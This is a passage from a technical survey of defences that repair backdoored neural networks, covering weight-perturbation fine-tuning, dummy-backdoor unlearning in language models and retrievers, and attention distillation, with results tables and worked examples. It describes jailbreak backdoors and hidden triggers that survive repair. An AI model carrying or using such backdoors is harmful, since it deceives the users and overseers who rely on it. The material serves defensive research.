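Changing the weights instead of the images doesn't require knowing how large the trigger is, but it can only find a backdoor whose neurons respond to clean images or can be made to respond by a small change to the weights. In the one-neuron example, changing $u$ has no effect on a clean frog image because $q$ is zero.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, first looked at why plain fine-tuning fails. They fine-tuned a network with a Blended backdoor for 100 epochs on 5% of the training data, and attack success fell only from 97.7% to 82.2%. The weights in the last convolutional layer had hardly changed. They then ranked the neurons by how much the trigger changed their activation. The gradients were small for all neurons and no larger for those most involved in the backdoor, although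 those neurons tended to have larger weights.

Their method, FT-SAM, makes use of this. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training technique that looks for weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly, and people normally use it to improve accuracy on new data. FT-SAM solves

$$\min_w \max_{\lVert T_w^{-1}\varepsilon\rVert_2 \le \rho} L(w + \varepsilon),$$

where $T_w$ is a diagonal matrix of the absolute values of the weights. The constraint measures each change relative to the weight's size, so large weights can move further. For each batch of clean images, FT-SAM computes the gradient $g = \nabla L(w)$, sets

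$$\varepsilon = \rho\,\frac{T_w^2\, g}{\lVert T_w\, g\rVert_2},$$

and then updates the original weights with the gradient at the perturbed point, $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w + \varepsilon)$. If two weights have the same gradient and one is three times as large, its perturbation is nine times as large.

Zhu and colleagues compared FT-SAM with plain fine-tuning and I-BAU, again with 5% clean data. The table gives attack success after repair:

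| Attack | CIFAR-10: fine-tuning | I-BAU | FT-SAM | Tiny ImageNet: fine-tuning | I-BAU | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.7% | 4.5% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 95.9% | 0.2% |
| Blended | 82.2% | 6.0% | 4.9% | 87.2% | 26.3% | 1.0% |
| Input-Aware | 65.9% | 8.9% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| LF | 93.9% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 94.1% | 94.3% | 3.6% |
| SSBA | 90.0% | 2.9% | 2.8% | 92.1% | 84.6% | 0.4% |
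| Trojan | 35.5% | 0.5% | 4.1% | 37.1% | 99.2% | 0.2% |
| WaNet | 1.3% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 69.8% | 0.8% |

FT-SAM matched plain fine-tuning's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but was 3.6 points lower on Tiny ImageNet. With only 1% clean data on CIFAR-10, attack success after FT-SAM was still between 0.8% and 4.6% across ten attacks. FT-SAM can also be applied after another repair method. After Adversarial Neuron Pruning, a Blended backdoor still had an attack success rate of 57.4%. Plain fine-tuning of the pruned model reduced this to 42.3%, while FT-SAM reduced it to 2.6%.

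Backdoors aren't always linked to large weights. Li, Jiang and Yi, whose pruning method relies on the same link, found backdoor filters with small weights in networks backdoored by some stronger attacks. FT-SAM would perturb those filters less.

BAN, from Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, reuses the inner step of Adversarial Neuron Pruning, with the same worst-case factors $1+\delta$ and $1+\xi$ for each neuron's weights and bias. It then fine-tunes all the weights instead of pruning, with the objective

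$$\min_{w,b}\; L(w, b) + \lambda L\big((1+\delta) \odot w,\, (1+\xi) \odot b\big).$$

The left term keeps the network accurate, and the right term trains it to stay accurate under the noise. Xu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 and trained for 25 epochs on 5% clean data. On a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, average attack success over five attacks fell from 99.3% to 2.2%, compared with 38.8% after plain fine-tuning with the same settings. Nearly all of the difference comes from BadNets (2.0% against 87.8%) and Blended (4.1% against 100%), since plain fine-tuning already brought the other three attacks below 5%. BAN also reduced attack success to 2.7% on a BadNets backdoor planted with 1% poisoning, where Min and colleagues had found plain fine-tuning almost useless.

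BAN did less well on a Swin Transformer. The Blended backdoor still succeeded 26.2% of the time, and clean accuracy fell from 85.5% to 79.2%. Plain fine-tuning left that backdoor's success rate at 100%.

### Does the search find the backdoor?

These methods usually reduce attack success more than plain fine-tuning does, and there is some evidence that they do so by activating the backdoor. Xu and colleagues found, as Wu and Wang had, that neuron noise made a backdoored network drift towards the attacker's target class. Xu and colleagues' clean network did not drift this way. Zhu and colleagues found that FT-SAM's gradients were larger for the neurons most involved in the backdoor, unlike those of plain fine-tuning.

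Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, subtracted the average internal features of clean images from those of triggered images to get a "backdoor direction". They found that a standard adversarial search could push images' features in the same direction. But they aimed the search at the attacker's target class, which the defender doesn't know, so a search for any wrong answer may behave differently.

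Part of the lead probably has a simpler explanation. A worst-case loss is higher than a clean loss, so it produces larger gradients and moves the weights further. The plain fine-tuning was also mild, with a learning rate of 0.005 in the BAN comparison and 0.01 in the FT-SAM comparison. In the *TARE* experiments, plain fine-tuning removed the BadNets backdoor when the rate was raised from 0.01 to 0.05. A higher learning rate would therefore have narrowed the gap for some attacks, although it would also have reduced accuracy.

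I-BAU's search can fail badly. On Tiny ImageNet, its attack success averaged 60.5% over eight attacks, compared with 41.8% for plain fine-tuning. Plain fine-tuning removed the BadNets and WaNet backdoors, but I-BAU did not. Zhu and colleagues suggest that larger images make the optimisation harder. Tiny ImageNet images have four times as many pixels as CIFAR-10 images, which also gives the search more ways to raise the loss that are unrelated to the backdoor. Results also vary between laboratories. Against Input-Aware on CIFAR-10, I-BAU left attack success at 8.9% in Zhu and colleagues' tests and 63.4% in Wei and colleagues', though both groups used BackdoorBench and 5% clean data.

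A low attack success rate doesn't prove that the search found the whole backdoor. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) report in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* that backdoors can remain dormant in repaired models. Abad and colleagues, whose tests included BAN, report that other triggers can still activate these backdoors.

### Object detectors

An object detector makes many predictions for each picture, and its backdoor may either mislabel an object or make it vanish. A search that simply maximises the detector's total loss spreads its effort over the background and over objects that don't matter. Dunnett and colleagues therefore designed a version that works on one object at a time:

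1. Pick an object that the detector already finds correctly, favouring those it is most confident about.
2. Change the pixels inside the object's box, by at most 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, towards whichever failure is closer. Either a wrong class rises above the detection threshold $\tau$, or every class falls below it.
3. Train on the original and altered pictures with the normal loss, plus an extra loss on the predictions for that object.

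The extra loss is

$$\text{softplus}(\tau - s_{\text{right}}) + \text{softplus}(s_{\text{wrong}} - \tau),$$

where $s_{\text{right}}$ is the score of the correct class, $s_{\text{wrong}}$ is the highest score of any other class, and softplus is a smooth version of ReLU. It pushes the correct class above the threshold and all others below it.

They compared this method with fine-tuning, pruning, the two combined, and FT-SAM, on three detector designs. These are median results, with 5% clean data unless the row gives another amount:

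| | Pascal VOC | MTSD |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, best of the four older methods | 94.5% | 65.3% |
| Attack success, new method | 16.3% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, new method with 1.25% clean data | 26.9% | 10.8% |
| Triggered objects correctly detected, best older method | 15.6% | 42.7% |
| Triggered objects correctly detected, new method | 67.6% | 86.1% |

The new method lowered the detectors' scores on clean images by up to a tenth. FT-SAM removed nearly all of the backdoor behavior from image classifiers but little of it from detectors, so a method's success on classifiers is a poor predictor of its success on detectors.

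The size limit in step 2 mattered for two of the three designs. A smaller limit removed less of the backdoor, and raising the limit from 8 to 32 also made the results worse. Dunnett and colleagues think a large limit admits so many unrelated adversarial examples that the useful ones have little effect. A defender would have to choose the limit without knowing the attack success rate.

The extra loss cut median attack success for backdoors that mislabel objects from 64.9% to 12.6% on Pascal VOC and from 23.9% to 1.4% on MTSD. For backdoors that make objects vanish, attack success changed little on Pascal VOC (36.4% to 37.9%) and rose from 13.8% to 25.1% on MTSD. Dunnett and colleagues still recommend the extra loss because the defender doesn't know which kind of backdoor the detector has.

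## Planting a known backdoor and unlearning it

A worst-case search may miss the backdoor. Instead of searching, a defender can plant a second backdoor with a trigger they choose, then train the model to ignore that trigger. Unlearning is easy when the trigger is known, because the defender can add it to clean inputs and train on the right answers. The defender hopes this training also disables the attacker's backdoor, whose trigger they have never seen. Most of the work on this idea dates from 2026 and concerns large language models.

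### Suppressing one backdoor with another

An earlier defence for image classifiers plants a backdoor and keeps it. Liu, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Yue (2023), in *Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game*, assume the defender still has the poisoned training data. An existing detector picks out 5% of the training images as suspicious, and a second method guesses their true labels. Where the guess differs from the given label, the defender puts a small black patch, the stamp, on the image and changes the label to the guess. A network trained on this data learns to assign images with the attacker's trigger to the target class unless they also carry the stamp. After training, the defender stamps every input.

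On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the defence lowered average attack success over five attacks from 99.5% to 0.5%, and clean accuracy from 94.0% to 92.4%. It suppresses the attacker's backdoor without removing it, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, so an image with the trigger but without the defender's stamp can still activate it. They also tried "backdoor vaccination", planting a known backdoor, defending against it and checking whether other backdoors weaken. Defending against BadNets weakened Blended and WaNet to some extent, in a test that assumed knowledge of the target class.

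*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) moves from suppressing backdoors to unlearning them. The researchers fine-tune a suspect language model so that two known triggers produce a harmless fixed sentence, then fine-tune it again to answer correctly despite those triggers. They argue that the first stage overwrites the attacker's backdoor, so that the attacker's trigger also tends to produce the defender's sentence and correcting that response corrects both. On a sentiment task, average attack success in three models of seven or eight billion weights fell from 95–99% to 3–6%. Plain fine-tuning on clean data left it at about 90% in two of the models and 41% in the third, Mistral, where the result depended on the trigger (1.6% for a single word and 100% for a long text).

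### A weight that both triggers use

A small network shows what has to be true for this to work. Let $k$ be 1 if the attacker's trigger is present and $d$ be 1 if the defender's is, and let both feed the same neuron:

$$z = p + v\,\text{ReLU}(u_k k + u_d d).$$

As before, $p$ measures resemblance to an airplane and the answer is "airplane" when $z$ is above 2. With $p = 0.5$, $v = 2$ and $u_k = u_d = 3$, a clean frog scores 0.5 and a frog with either trigger scores 6.5. The defender now trains on frogs with the known trigger, using the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}z^2$. The gradient is $zu_d$ for $v$ and $zv$ for $u_d$. For $u_k$ it is zero, because $k$ is zero in all these images. With steps of size 0.06, and $p$ held fixed, the weights and scores change as follows:

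| Steps | $v$ | $u_d$ | Score with the known trigger | Score with the attacker's trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 6.50 | 6.50 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 2.22 | 2.34 | 2.99 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 2.10 | 1.59 | 2.05 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 2.05 | 1.15 | 1.45 |

The attacker's trigger stops working because it depends on $v$, even though training never changes $u_k$. It stops working later than the known trigger, so a defender who quit after two steps, when the planted backdoor was gone, would have left the attacker's backdoor working.

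The method works only if the backdoors share some internal mechanism and unlearning changes the shared part. If each trigger had its own neuron and outgoing weight, the attacker's score would stay at 6.5 however long training continued. Even with a shared neuron, if training had lowered only $u_d$, the known trigger would have stopped working but the attacker's trigger would still have worked through that neuron.

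### Evidence for shared mechanisms

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, looked for sharing in language models with two "jailbreak" backdoors, whose triggers make the model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. For each trigger $t$ and layer $\ell$ they computed the average change in activation that the trigger causes,

$$\text{TAC}_\ell(t) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\left[h_\ell(x_t) - h_\ell(x)\right],$$

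where $x_t$ is prompt $x$ with the trigger, $h_\ell$ is the activation at the last token (a word or piece of a word), and $D$ is a set of 50 prompts. They then compared the directions of the two changes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

The triggers were of three types: an inserted word or string, a writing style, and a sentence structure. From the middle layers onwards, two backdoors with the same type of trigger had similarities of 0.8 to 1.0. Some pairs with different types of trigger still reached 0.6 to 0.8.

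Two jailbroken answers to the same request resemble each other, though, and this alone might make the activations similar. Iwahana and colleagues first checked prompts where the two triggers produced quite different answers. Similarity stayed high, but only four of 99 prompts qualified. They also jailbroke the model with an optimised suffix that needs no backdoor. On 16 prompts where all three answers nearly matched, the two backdoors' activations were more similar to each other than either's were to the suffix's. This is decent evidence that the backdoors share something beyond their output. However, both backdoors in these comparisons came from a single fine-tuning run, which may itself encourage sharing. A defender who downloads a finished model has to plant the second backdoor later.

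### Dummy backdoors in language models

The repair that Iwahana and colleagues propose has two stages. For a finished model they work as follows:

1. Fine-tune on 200 harmful requests that contain a known trigger, the word "BadMagic", paired with harmful answers. Include requests without the trigger, paired with refusals, so that the model doesn't become harmful in general. This plants the "dummy" backdoor.
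2. Fine-tune on 200 harmful requests with the same trigger, now paired with refusals.

Both stages use LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Together, the stages took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor. The attacker's trigger was a random string, Shakespearean style or an unusual sentence structure. Attack success was the share of 99 triggered harmful requests that the model did not refuse. It fell from 55–93% to 0–7% in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B.

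For Llama they compared five other repairs. The right-hand column gives the range of a helpfulness score out of 10 across the three attacks.

| Repair | Random string | Style | Sentence structure | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 92.9% | 77.8% | 5.0–5.3 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.6% | 87.9% | 24.2% | 5.3–5.4 |
| Pruning | 74.7% | 91.9% | 70.7% | 5.0–5.5 |
| 4-bit quantisation | 82.8% | 87.9% | 68.7% | 4.8–5.1 |
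| CROW | 75.8% | 90.9% | 76.8% | 4.9–5.3 |
| BEEAR | 8.1% | 58.6% | 16.2% | 1.6–4.7 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.0% | 7.1% | 2.0% | 5.2–5.4 |

CROW trains neighbouring layers to have similar activations even when the input is slightly perturbed. BEEAR, a worst-case method, searches for a change to one layer's activations that makes the model begin its answer with "Sure", then trains the model to refuse despite that change. BEEAR was the only competitive alternative, but it nearly ruined the model in the random-string test. The pruning result is weak evidence about pruning in general, because the test removed only half of the LoRA weights, or about 0.15% of all weights.

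The dummy backdoor lowered Mistral's helpfulness score from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2. This is a substantial drop, though Iwahana and colleagues report "no substantial degradation."

The fine-tuning row shows that training on refusals is not enough without a trigger in the prompts. But the planting stage may matter less than the theory implies. In one variant, the known trigger was a paraphrase in the style of the Bible. The received models already complied with 72% to 86% of harmful requests in that style before a dummy backdoor was planted, so planting one had little to add. The repair still cut the attacker's success to 2% or less. The models may simply have learned to refuse harmful requests however oddly they are worded.

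Two tests with other aims are harder to explain that way. In one, both triggers made Mistral begin its answer with "You are stupid". The repair reduced the attacker's success from at least 96% to at most 3%, and no refusals were involved. In the other, the defender planted the dummy during the original fine-tuning, and both triggers caused wrong answers to school mathematics problems. Unlearning the dummy raised Llama's accuracy on problems with the attacker's trigger from 2% to 70.5%, close to its 72% without a trigger.

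In all these tests the defender knew what the attacker's backdoor did. When the dummy produced the insult and the attacker's backdoor was a jailbreak, unlearning removed the dummy almost completely, but attack success fell only from 79.8% to 61.6% in Llama and from 82.8% to 48.5% in Qwen, and it rose by one percentage point in Mistral. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummies with different aims, but a language model can misbehave in so many ways that no set would cover them all. They did not test an attacker who knows about the method and designs a backdoor with unusual activation changes.

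### Eight backdoors in one model

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, measured the spread of unlearning more directly. In six models from three families, each with eight backdoors, they unlearned one backdoor at a time. Each trigger was a sequence of three rare words. The backdoors made a model switch to French or German, write something positive or negative, use only capitals or only lower case, or produce "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

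Unlearning consisted of 20 training steps on ordinary web text, with the trigger inserted in 1% of the passages and the text after it left unchanged. This used about 84 million tokens, a much bigger intervention than 200 prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same amount of training on text without triggers left the backdoors intact. Unlearning the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors suppressed the French one, but unlearning the "Bob" backdoor hardly affected it. The two fixed-sentence backdoors generally survived the unlearning of the other six. Scores on three general benchmarks stayed within about a point of those after training without triggers, except in the smallest Llama, where one score differed by more.

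Backdoors with different aims can evidently share enough that unlearning one weakens another, which the jailbreak experiments alone would not suggest. This may be because all eight triggers had the same form. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that a model could learn to ignore strings of rare words in general. When they replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis, unlearning the French backdoor had little effect on the positive-text backdoor, but unlearning the positive-text backdoor did weaken the French one. They attribute the limited transfer to the choice of pair, since other pairs had shown more transfer to begin with.

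The Gaperon models are a more realistic test because their makers planted the French and German backdoors during the original training. Bouger and colleagues added the other six afterwards, as a defender would. Unlearning the lower-case backdoor made both older backdoors less successful, so the effect can transfer to a backdoor planted at an earlier stage of training.

To explain which backdoors fall together, they measured how far each part of the model moves during unlearning. Let $\bar{d}_i^{(\ell)}$ be the average change in the activation of component $\ell$, on inputs with the target backdoor's trigger, after unlearning run $i$. The distance between two runs is

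$$\text{CASD}_{i,j} = \sum_\ell \left|\bar{d}_i^{(\ell)} - \bar{d}_j^{(\ell)}\right|.$$

The reference was the run that unlearned the target backdoor itself. The closer another run came to this reference, the lower the target's remaining attack success, with rank correlations of about 0.9 in the Llama and Qwen models and 0.7 in the Gaperon models. Attack success stayed high until the distance fell below a threshold, then dropped sharply.

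This explains less than the correlations suggest, because the activations come from triggered inputs. They partly reflect whether the backdoor still fires, so any run that disables it will tend to look like the reference. A defender also can't use the measure to predict success, because computing it requires the trigger, which the defender doesn't know.

### A retriever whose backdoor survived

BPO, by Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), applies the same idea to image classifiers. The defender overwrites the attacker's backdoor with a new one, then unlearns the new one while penalising large weights. *Backdoor in the Loop*, by Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026), adapts it to a text retriever, the component that picks documents for a language model to read before it answers. The word "author" in a question triggered the attacker's backdoor and made the retriever return useless documents.

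They used 27,500 clean question-document pairs. One version of the planted backdoor matched each question containing the defender's trigger to some other question's document, and the other version matched all such questions to a single document. The table gives F1 scores (overlap with the correct answer, in per cent) for the final answers on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents.

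| | Without the attacker's trigger | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 57.0 | 28.1 |
| BPO, different documents | 53.6 | 27.5 |
| BPO, single document | 56.0 | 26.0 |

In the single-document version, the planted document won 100% of the time on a sample of training pairs after overwriting, and 0% after unlearning. The defender had completely removed the planted backdoor, but the attacker's backdoor had not weakened. Results on a second question set were similar. Fine-tuning on clean pairs for up to 30 epochs also failed, with or without first pruning 30% of the weights, and left a gap of at least 28 points on HotpotQA.

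Xu and colleagues point out that BPO was a method for supervised image tasks, and their version uses its own optimiser and training lengths. The failure therefore counts against the general premise but not against BPO on images. The starting scores in the BPO test match those of a backdoor that always promotes one particular document. If that was the backdoor being tested, the single-document version planted a backdoor with the same kind of aim, and the unlearning still did not spread to the original.

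### Testing the premise

These experiments differ in the attacker's aim, the form of the trigger, the stage of training and the amount of unlearning, mostly in several of these at once. To find out when the premise holds, researchers would need to change one factor at a time and always plant the dummy after the attacker's backdoor. A control that skips planting and trains directly on the known trigger with correct answers would show whether the dummy backdoor is needed. To test whether the two backdoors share a mechanism, researchers could switch off, in the original model, only the components that unlearning changed most. If the attacker's trigger then fails too, while ordinary behaviour survives, both backdoors depend on the same components.

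A defender can't run that last test without the attacker's trigger, and the retriever shows that success against the known trigger proves nothing about the unknown one. The defender could instead rehearse on a copy of the suspect model by planting several stand-ins for the attacker's backdoor, with varied triggers and aims, then planting and unlearning the dummy and checking which stand-ins survive. Any survivor would be a clear warning. If all of them disappeared, that would be weaker evidence, because the stand-ins would have come from the defender's training recipe and not the attacker's.

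## Distillation from a cleaner teacher

Knowledge distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Engineers mostly use it to compress a large network into a small one. In its basic form, the student learns to match the teacher's class probabilities by lowering the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(p_T \,\|\, p_S) = \sum_j p_{T,j} \log \frac{p_{T,j}}{p_{S,j}},$$

where $p_{T,j}$ and $p_{S,j}$ are the probabilities that teacher and student give to class $j$. The divergence is zero when the two agree on every class.

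When a defender repairs a network by distillation, the backdoored network is the student, and the teacher needs to have a weaker backdoor or none. Using the backdoored network as its own teacher achieves little. When Wu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tried this on a sentiment classifier in *BeDKD*, the average success rate over six attacks fell only from 95.95% to 92.91%. A clean teacher of equal quality would work better, but a defender who had one could use it instead of repairing the student.

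The best-known method fine-tunes the backdoored network to create the teacher. This teacher often keeps part of the backdoor, so it is not obvious how it could clean a student that started from the same weights.

### Neural Attention Distillation

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, train the student to match the places in a picture where the teacher is most active, instead of the teacher's answers. If $F_c$ is the grid of activations in channel $c$ of a layer with $C$ channels, the layer's attention map is

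$$A(F) = \sum_{c=1}^{C} |F_c|^2,$$

which has one number for each position in the grid. The method, NAD, works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the backdoored network on the clean set for ten epochs, then freeze it. This is the teacher.
2. Run a batch of clean images through the teacher and through the original backdoored network, which is the student.
3. Compute both networks' attention maps after each group of residual blocks, and divide each map by its length, so that only its pattern counts.
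4. Move the student's weights one step in the direction that lowers the ordinary loss on the labels plus the mismatch between the maps.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until accuracy on held-out clean images stops improving.

The mismatch at layer $l$ and the total loss are

$$L_l = \left\| \frac{A(F_T^l)}{\|A(F_T^l)\|_2} - \frac{A(F_S^l)}{\|A(F_S^l)\|_2} \right\|_2, \qquad L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{CE}} + \beta \sum_{l=1}^{K} L_l,$$

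where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the loss on the labels, $K$ is the number of groups (three here) and $\beta$ sets the strength of the matching.

For example, a layer might have two channels and a two-by-two grid of positions. On a clean image of a frog, channel 1 responds to the frog in the upper half. Channel 2 detects the white square, but in the student it also responds slightly to the empty lower right corner. Fine-tuning has silenced channel 2 in the teacher.

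| Position | Student, channel 1 | Student, channel 2 | Student's map | Normalised | Teacher's map | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0.70 | 4 | 0.71 |
| Upper right | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0.70 | 4 | 0.71 |
| Lower left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower right | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |

The mismatch is 0.17, nearly all of it from the corner, so training pushes channel 2 down. The push weakens as the channel gets quieter. The slope of the mismatch with respect to the corner activation is about 0.34 at an activation of 1, 0.035 at 0.1, and zero at 0. Li and colleagues write that attention maps give backdoor neurons extra gradient even when clean images don't activate them. Under their formula, this can't happen for a completely silent channel, because the derivative of a squared activation is zero at zero. Like plain fine-tuning, NAD can affect a silent channel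 only by changing the layers before it.

### Results with 5% clean data

Li and colleagues tested NAD on a small, 16-layer WideResNet, a variant of the ResNet. They used German traffic signs for the Refool attack, which adds a faint reflection to each image, and CIFAR-10 for the other attacks. They compared NAD with other methods, including mode-connectivity repair, which looks for a cleaner network along a path between two sets of weights.

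| Attack | No repair | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Mode-connectivity repair | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 17.18% | 99.73% | 4.65% | 4.77% |
| Trojan | 100% | 71.76% | 41.00% | 41.25% | 19.63% |
| Blended | 99.97% | 36.60% | 93.62% | 64.33% | 4.04% |
| Clean-label patch | 99.21% | 75.08% | 29.88% | 32.95% | 9.18% |
| SIG | 99.91% | 9.18% | 74.26% | 1.62% | 2.52% |
| Refool | 95.16% | 14.38% | 63.49% | 8.76% | 3.18% |
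| Average attack success | 99.04% | 37.36% | 67.00% | 25.59% | 7.22% |
| Average clean accuracy | 83.50% | 80.61% | 80.50% | 79.81% | 80.83% |

NAD lowered clean accuracy by 2.66 points, slightly less than the other methods. Since its teachers are also fine-tuned networks, the fine-tuning column roughly shows how much of the backdoor they retained. For the clean-label patch, that was about 75%, but the student ended at 9%.

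The fine-pruning column looks odd because fine-pruning ends with fine-tuning, yet it left BadNets almost untouched while fine-tuning alone removed most of it. Li and colleagues think the network's last layer is so small that the same neurons serve both the backdoor and the ordinary task. They also chose the amount of pruning to match NAD's clean accuracy, which may have been a poor choice for this network. NAD's lead over fine-tuning is therefore more informative than its lead over fine-pruning.

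"Neural Attention Distillation" (NAD) also tests its method against an attack designed to defeat it. The attack moves the BadNets square to the middle of the image, where the network already focuses on clean images. With the square at full contrast, attack success was 90.77% after fine-tuning and 5.83% after NAD.

### Why it might work

According to Li and colleagues, fine-tuning weakens the network's response to the trigger and strengthens its response to ordinary content. The trigger's effect may be spread over many channels. Summing over the channels combines it into one number per position, which the student can match.

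The best evidence offered for matching attention maps is a comparison with matching raw activations. When the student matched the teacher's activations channel by channel, a BadNets backdoor still succeeded 98.44% of the time, compared with 3.81% when it matched attention maps. But fine-tuning with no matching reduced the success rate to 17.18%, so matching raw activations seems to have preserved the backdoor. On clean images, the teacher's activations are probably close to the student's, so a student that has to match all of them can't change much. In a layer with 64 channels, the attention map has only one sixty-fourth as many numbers as the activations, so matching it leaves the student's weights freer to change.

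NAD may also work partly by disrupting the network. In one BadNets test, clean accuracy fell from 85.9% to 47.3% in the first epoch, and attack success fell to 1.4%. By the fifth epoch, clean accuracy had recovered to 81.6%, with attack success at 4.2%. This resembles fine-tuning with very large steps, which can also remove a backdoor by changing the weights substantially. A control that pulled the student equally strongly towards arbitrary attention maps would show how much the teacher's maps matter.

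The same test shows how noisy such results are. Li and colleagues compared four kinds of attention map, including the sum of the absolute activations and their mean. These two maps differ only by a constant factor, which the normalisation cancels, so they define the same loss. Yet after five epochs, attack success was 6.9% with the sum and 12.3% with the mean. The gap must come from chance or some other difference between the runs. Squaring the activations lowered attack success to between 4% and 5% with either the sum or the mean, so it probably helps.

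### How clean the teacher has to be

Li and colleagues tested different combinations of teacher and student. Pairing a backdoored teacher with a fine-tuned student lowered attack success only slightly. A teacher trained from scratch on the 5% clean set, and so never on poisoned data, cut average attack success by more than 80% and did better than the fine-tuned teacher against the Trojan attack. It also reduced accuracy more, because a network trained on so little data is a poor classifier.

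The teacher doesn't have to share the student's architecture either. Distilling from five teachers of different depths and widths, all trained from scratch on the clean set, reduced the attack success rate of a BadNets backdoor from 100% to between 3.0% and 4.7%. The teachers were only 61% to 65% accurate, but their students reached 75% to 79% because they started from good weights and also trained on the labels. With a fine-tuned teacher, the student reached 81%.

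Attack success also dropped sharply when both teacher and student were fine-tuned networks, which is hard to explain. If they started as the same network, their attention maps already matched, and the matching term could only keep the student's maps from changing. The improvement would then have to come from the extra training on labels, but Li and colleagues report that repeated fine-tuning brought no gain against BadNets.

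In later experiments, NAD usually had little or no advantage over plain fine-tuning. Using BackdoorBench's repair settings, Xu and colleagues measured a BadNets attack success rate of 1.4% after NAD on the benchmark's own networks. With the same settings, the rate on networks they trained with their own recipe was 48% after NAD and 37% after fine-tuning.

*NT-ML* (Huo and Wolter, 2025) also compared NAD with fine-tuning, using ResNet-18 networks and 5% clean data. The BPP attack reduces the number of colours in an image, and Narcissus is a clean-label attack that needs only public data to design its trigger.

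| Attack | CIFAR-10: fine-tuning | NAD | German traffic signs: fine-tuning | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.6% | 3.7% | 25.7% | 12.7% |
| WaNet | 0.9% | 0.9% | 29.8% | 18.0% |
| BPP | 2.2% | 4.7% | 67.1% | 63.9% |
| Clean-label patch | 54.4% | 44.9% | 10.9% | 11.9% |
| Refool | 3.9% | 4.2% | 30.8% | 27.9% |
| Narcissus | 14.1% | 13.3% | 18.8% | 16.0% |
| Average | 13.2% | 12.0% | 30.5% | 25.1% |

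Where fine-tuning failed, NAD mostly failed too, and it never did better by more than 13 points. It did preserve accuracy better on CIFAR-10, by 2.5 points. The large gap between student and teacher in the original paper is therefore not something a defender should count on. (Huo and Wolter's own method trains two networks that learn from each other, and brought the CIFAR-10 average down to 3.3%, but it requires the poisoned training data.)

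### The loss weight and when to stop

Li and colleagues set $\beta$ separately for each attack, but a defender who doesn't know the attack can't do this. They also offer a rule that needs only clean data, which is to raise $\beta$ until clean accuracy falls below an acceptable level. This is reasonable because a larger $\beta$ always weakened the backdoor in their tests, though at $\beta = 50{,}000$ the network lost more than half of its accuracy.

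Training for too long can also make the student overfit to its partly cleaned teacher, as it began to do in 20-epoch runs against BadNets and the clean-label patch. Stopping when clean accuracy levelled off, at around the fifth epoch, avoided this. Using the repaired student as the teacher for another round didn't help, and in some cases attack success rose by about two points.

### Matching relations between layers

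NAD compares each layer of the student with the same layer of the teacher. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, also compare how the layers relate to one another. They treat each network as a graph whose nodes are its attention maps. The edge between layers $i$ and $j$ is the distance between their maps after resizing,

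$$E^{ij} = \left\| \Gamma(A^i) - \Gamma(A^j) \right\|_2,$$

where $\Gamma$ brings both maps to the same size. The student trains on the labels plus three extra losses. The node loss is NAD's mismatch, averaged over the layers. The edge loss is the average squared difference between the teacher's edges and the student's. The embedding loss compares every student map with every teacher map, and gives more weight to pairs that a small learned component rates as related.

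With 5% clean data, the average results over six attacks were:

| Training | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 87.53% | 81.66% |
| Labels only (fine-tuning) | 6.29% | 79.31% |
| Labels and nodes (NAD) | 5.70% | 79.04% |
| Labels, nodes and edges | 3.03% | 79.88% |
| All losses | 2.41% | 80.38% |

The edges contributed most of the improvement over NAD, but there was little room for improvement because fine-tuning alone had already removed most of the backdoors. Fine-tuning cut the Trojan attack's success rate to 3.57% in Xia and colleagues' tests, but only to 71.76% in Li and colleagues' tests. Xia and colleagues had poisoned 20% of the training data for five of the six attacks, whereas Li and colleagues poisoned 5% to 10%. This may explain the difference, since Min and colleagues found that heavily poisoned networks are easier to repair. The clean-label attack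 was also weak before any repair, with a success rate of 45.94%. These tests don't show whether the graph helps with backdoors that survive fine-tuning.

### A small teacher for a large language model

Full fine-tuning of a large language model is expensive, so many users rely on LoRA, which often leaves a backdoor in place. W2SDefense, by Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*, uses a much smaller model as the teacher. The defender downloads a clean copy of BERT, an older language model with 110 million weights, and trains all of it on clean data for the task. The backdoored student has seven or eight billion weights and trains through LoRA with the loss

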